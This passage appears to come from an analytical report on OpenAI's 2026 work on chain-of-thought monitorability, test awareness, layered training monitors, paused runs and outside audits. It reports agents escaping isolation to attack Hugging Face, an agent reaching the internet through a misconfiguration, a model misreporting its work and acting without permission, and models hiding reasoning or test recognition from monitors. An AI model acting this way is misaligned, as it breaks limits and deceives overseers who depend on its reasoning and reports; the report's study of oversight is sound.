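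The fall in monitorability makes the flag count hard to interpret. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times, but the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases and only 40 of Astra's. The flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. The size of this effect depends on how much the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, since actions such as deleting data are visible without it. OpenAI also reports fewer destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, which is better evidence of improvement because monitors can detect such actions directly.

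In an earlier study of whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI described that reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of such a change using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, because a model that can solve a problem this way has less need to write down its plan. The second is how well the model can control what it writes.

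Better text prediction during initial training and some changes in model design improved models' silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. If so, keeping graders away from the reasoning can prevent one cause of the problem, but monitoring will still become harder.

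A loss of readable reasoning would affect other held-out tests too. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. The models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real-use cases.

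Surprisingly, the models did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, possibly because they sometimes misunderstood the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they should resist malicious instructions planted in the task. The researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

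This comparison was possible only because the models wrote down their guesses. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognize a test and setting thresholds that block further progress. A model that recognizes tests just as often but stops writing it down would be less likely to trigger such a threshold.

### Which readings have changed a decision

Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show which kinds of evidence it acted on:

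| Decision | What OpenAI had observed |
|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks, announced in August | An attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability |
| Released GPT-6 Astra in September | Lower monitorability, but better results on alignment tests |
| Paused training of its most capable models in September | An agent that had reached the live internet from a training run |
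| Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Worse results on alignment tests |

No entry shows that a fall in monitorability alone stopped a run or a release. For Astra, OpenAI responded by monitoring more, both internally and in all outside use of the model with tools. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) claims that outside testers had told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. The podcast is second-hand commentary, but the difficulty it describes fits OpenAI's findings that Astra recognized about half of the tests and wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

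The September pause is the best example of a monitor interrupting training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, then reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the whole transcript. When a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Because the breach was an action, the monitors might have caught it even if there had been no sign of it in the model's reasoning.

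OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar kinds of attack.

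Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also gives its response teams 30 minutes from when they receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule requires evidence that continuing is safe, whereas EvalStop lets a run continue until evidence against it accumulates. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

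GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to a developer rejecting a finished model because of a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

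It is not known whether OpenAI had kept those tests out of training. This matters less for a rejection than for an approval, because training on a test weakens the evidence from a pass but not from a failure. The same uncertainty is a bigger problem for GPT-6 Astra, whose good results supported its release. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. If those graders resembled the later tests, the results are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

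OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. If it adjusts the training until a version passes the same tests, passing will mean less than it would have on a first attempt. The menu of OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for software developers, already lists a GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is unclear from the page whether that model came from the same base model.

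### Who can see the results

The training guidelines would spread these decisions among several people. According to Bu, someone outside the team that wrote a safety case must write a dissenting report, and the team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of its foundation's board, would have access to the case, and auditors would get enough access to verify it.

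OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two months later, is less definite in places about the company's practice. It states that OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. But it says only that an internal advisory group *may* review the decisions and that the committee *may* oversee them, and it sets no minimum level of monitorability for a model to advance.

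In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations examine parts of its work. One of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), its staff can read raw chains of thought and safety-case documents. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish results about such models. OpenAI can also request the removal of confidential information, but a board committee will receive the unredacted report.

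Two of the other assessments are directly relevant to whether reasoning still works as a check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The evaluation organization METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read the monitoring records.

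Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that the evaluators have much less access than an employee has. Apollo could still find a grader that had read the reasoning, because it has access to training data and records of training interventions, but finding one is not the stated purpose of its work. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for a broader test of the monitors themselves but have not settled its scope yet.
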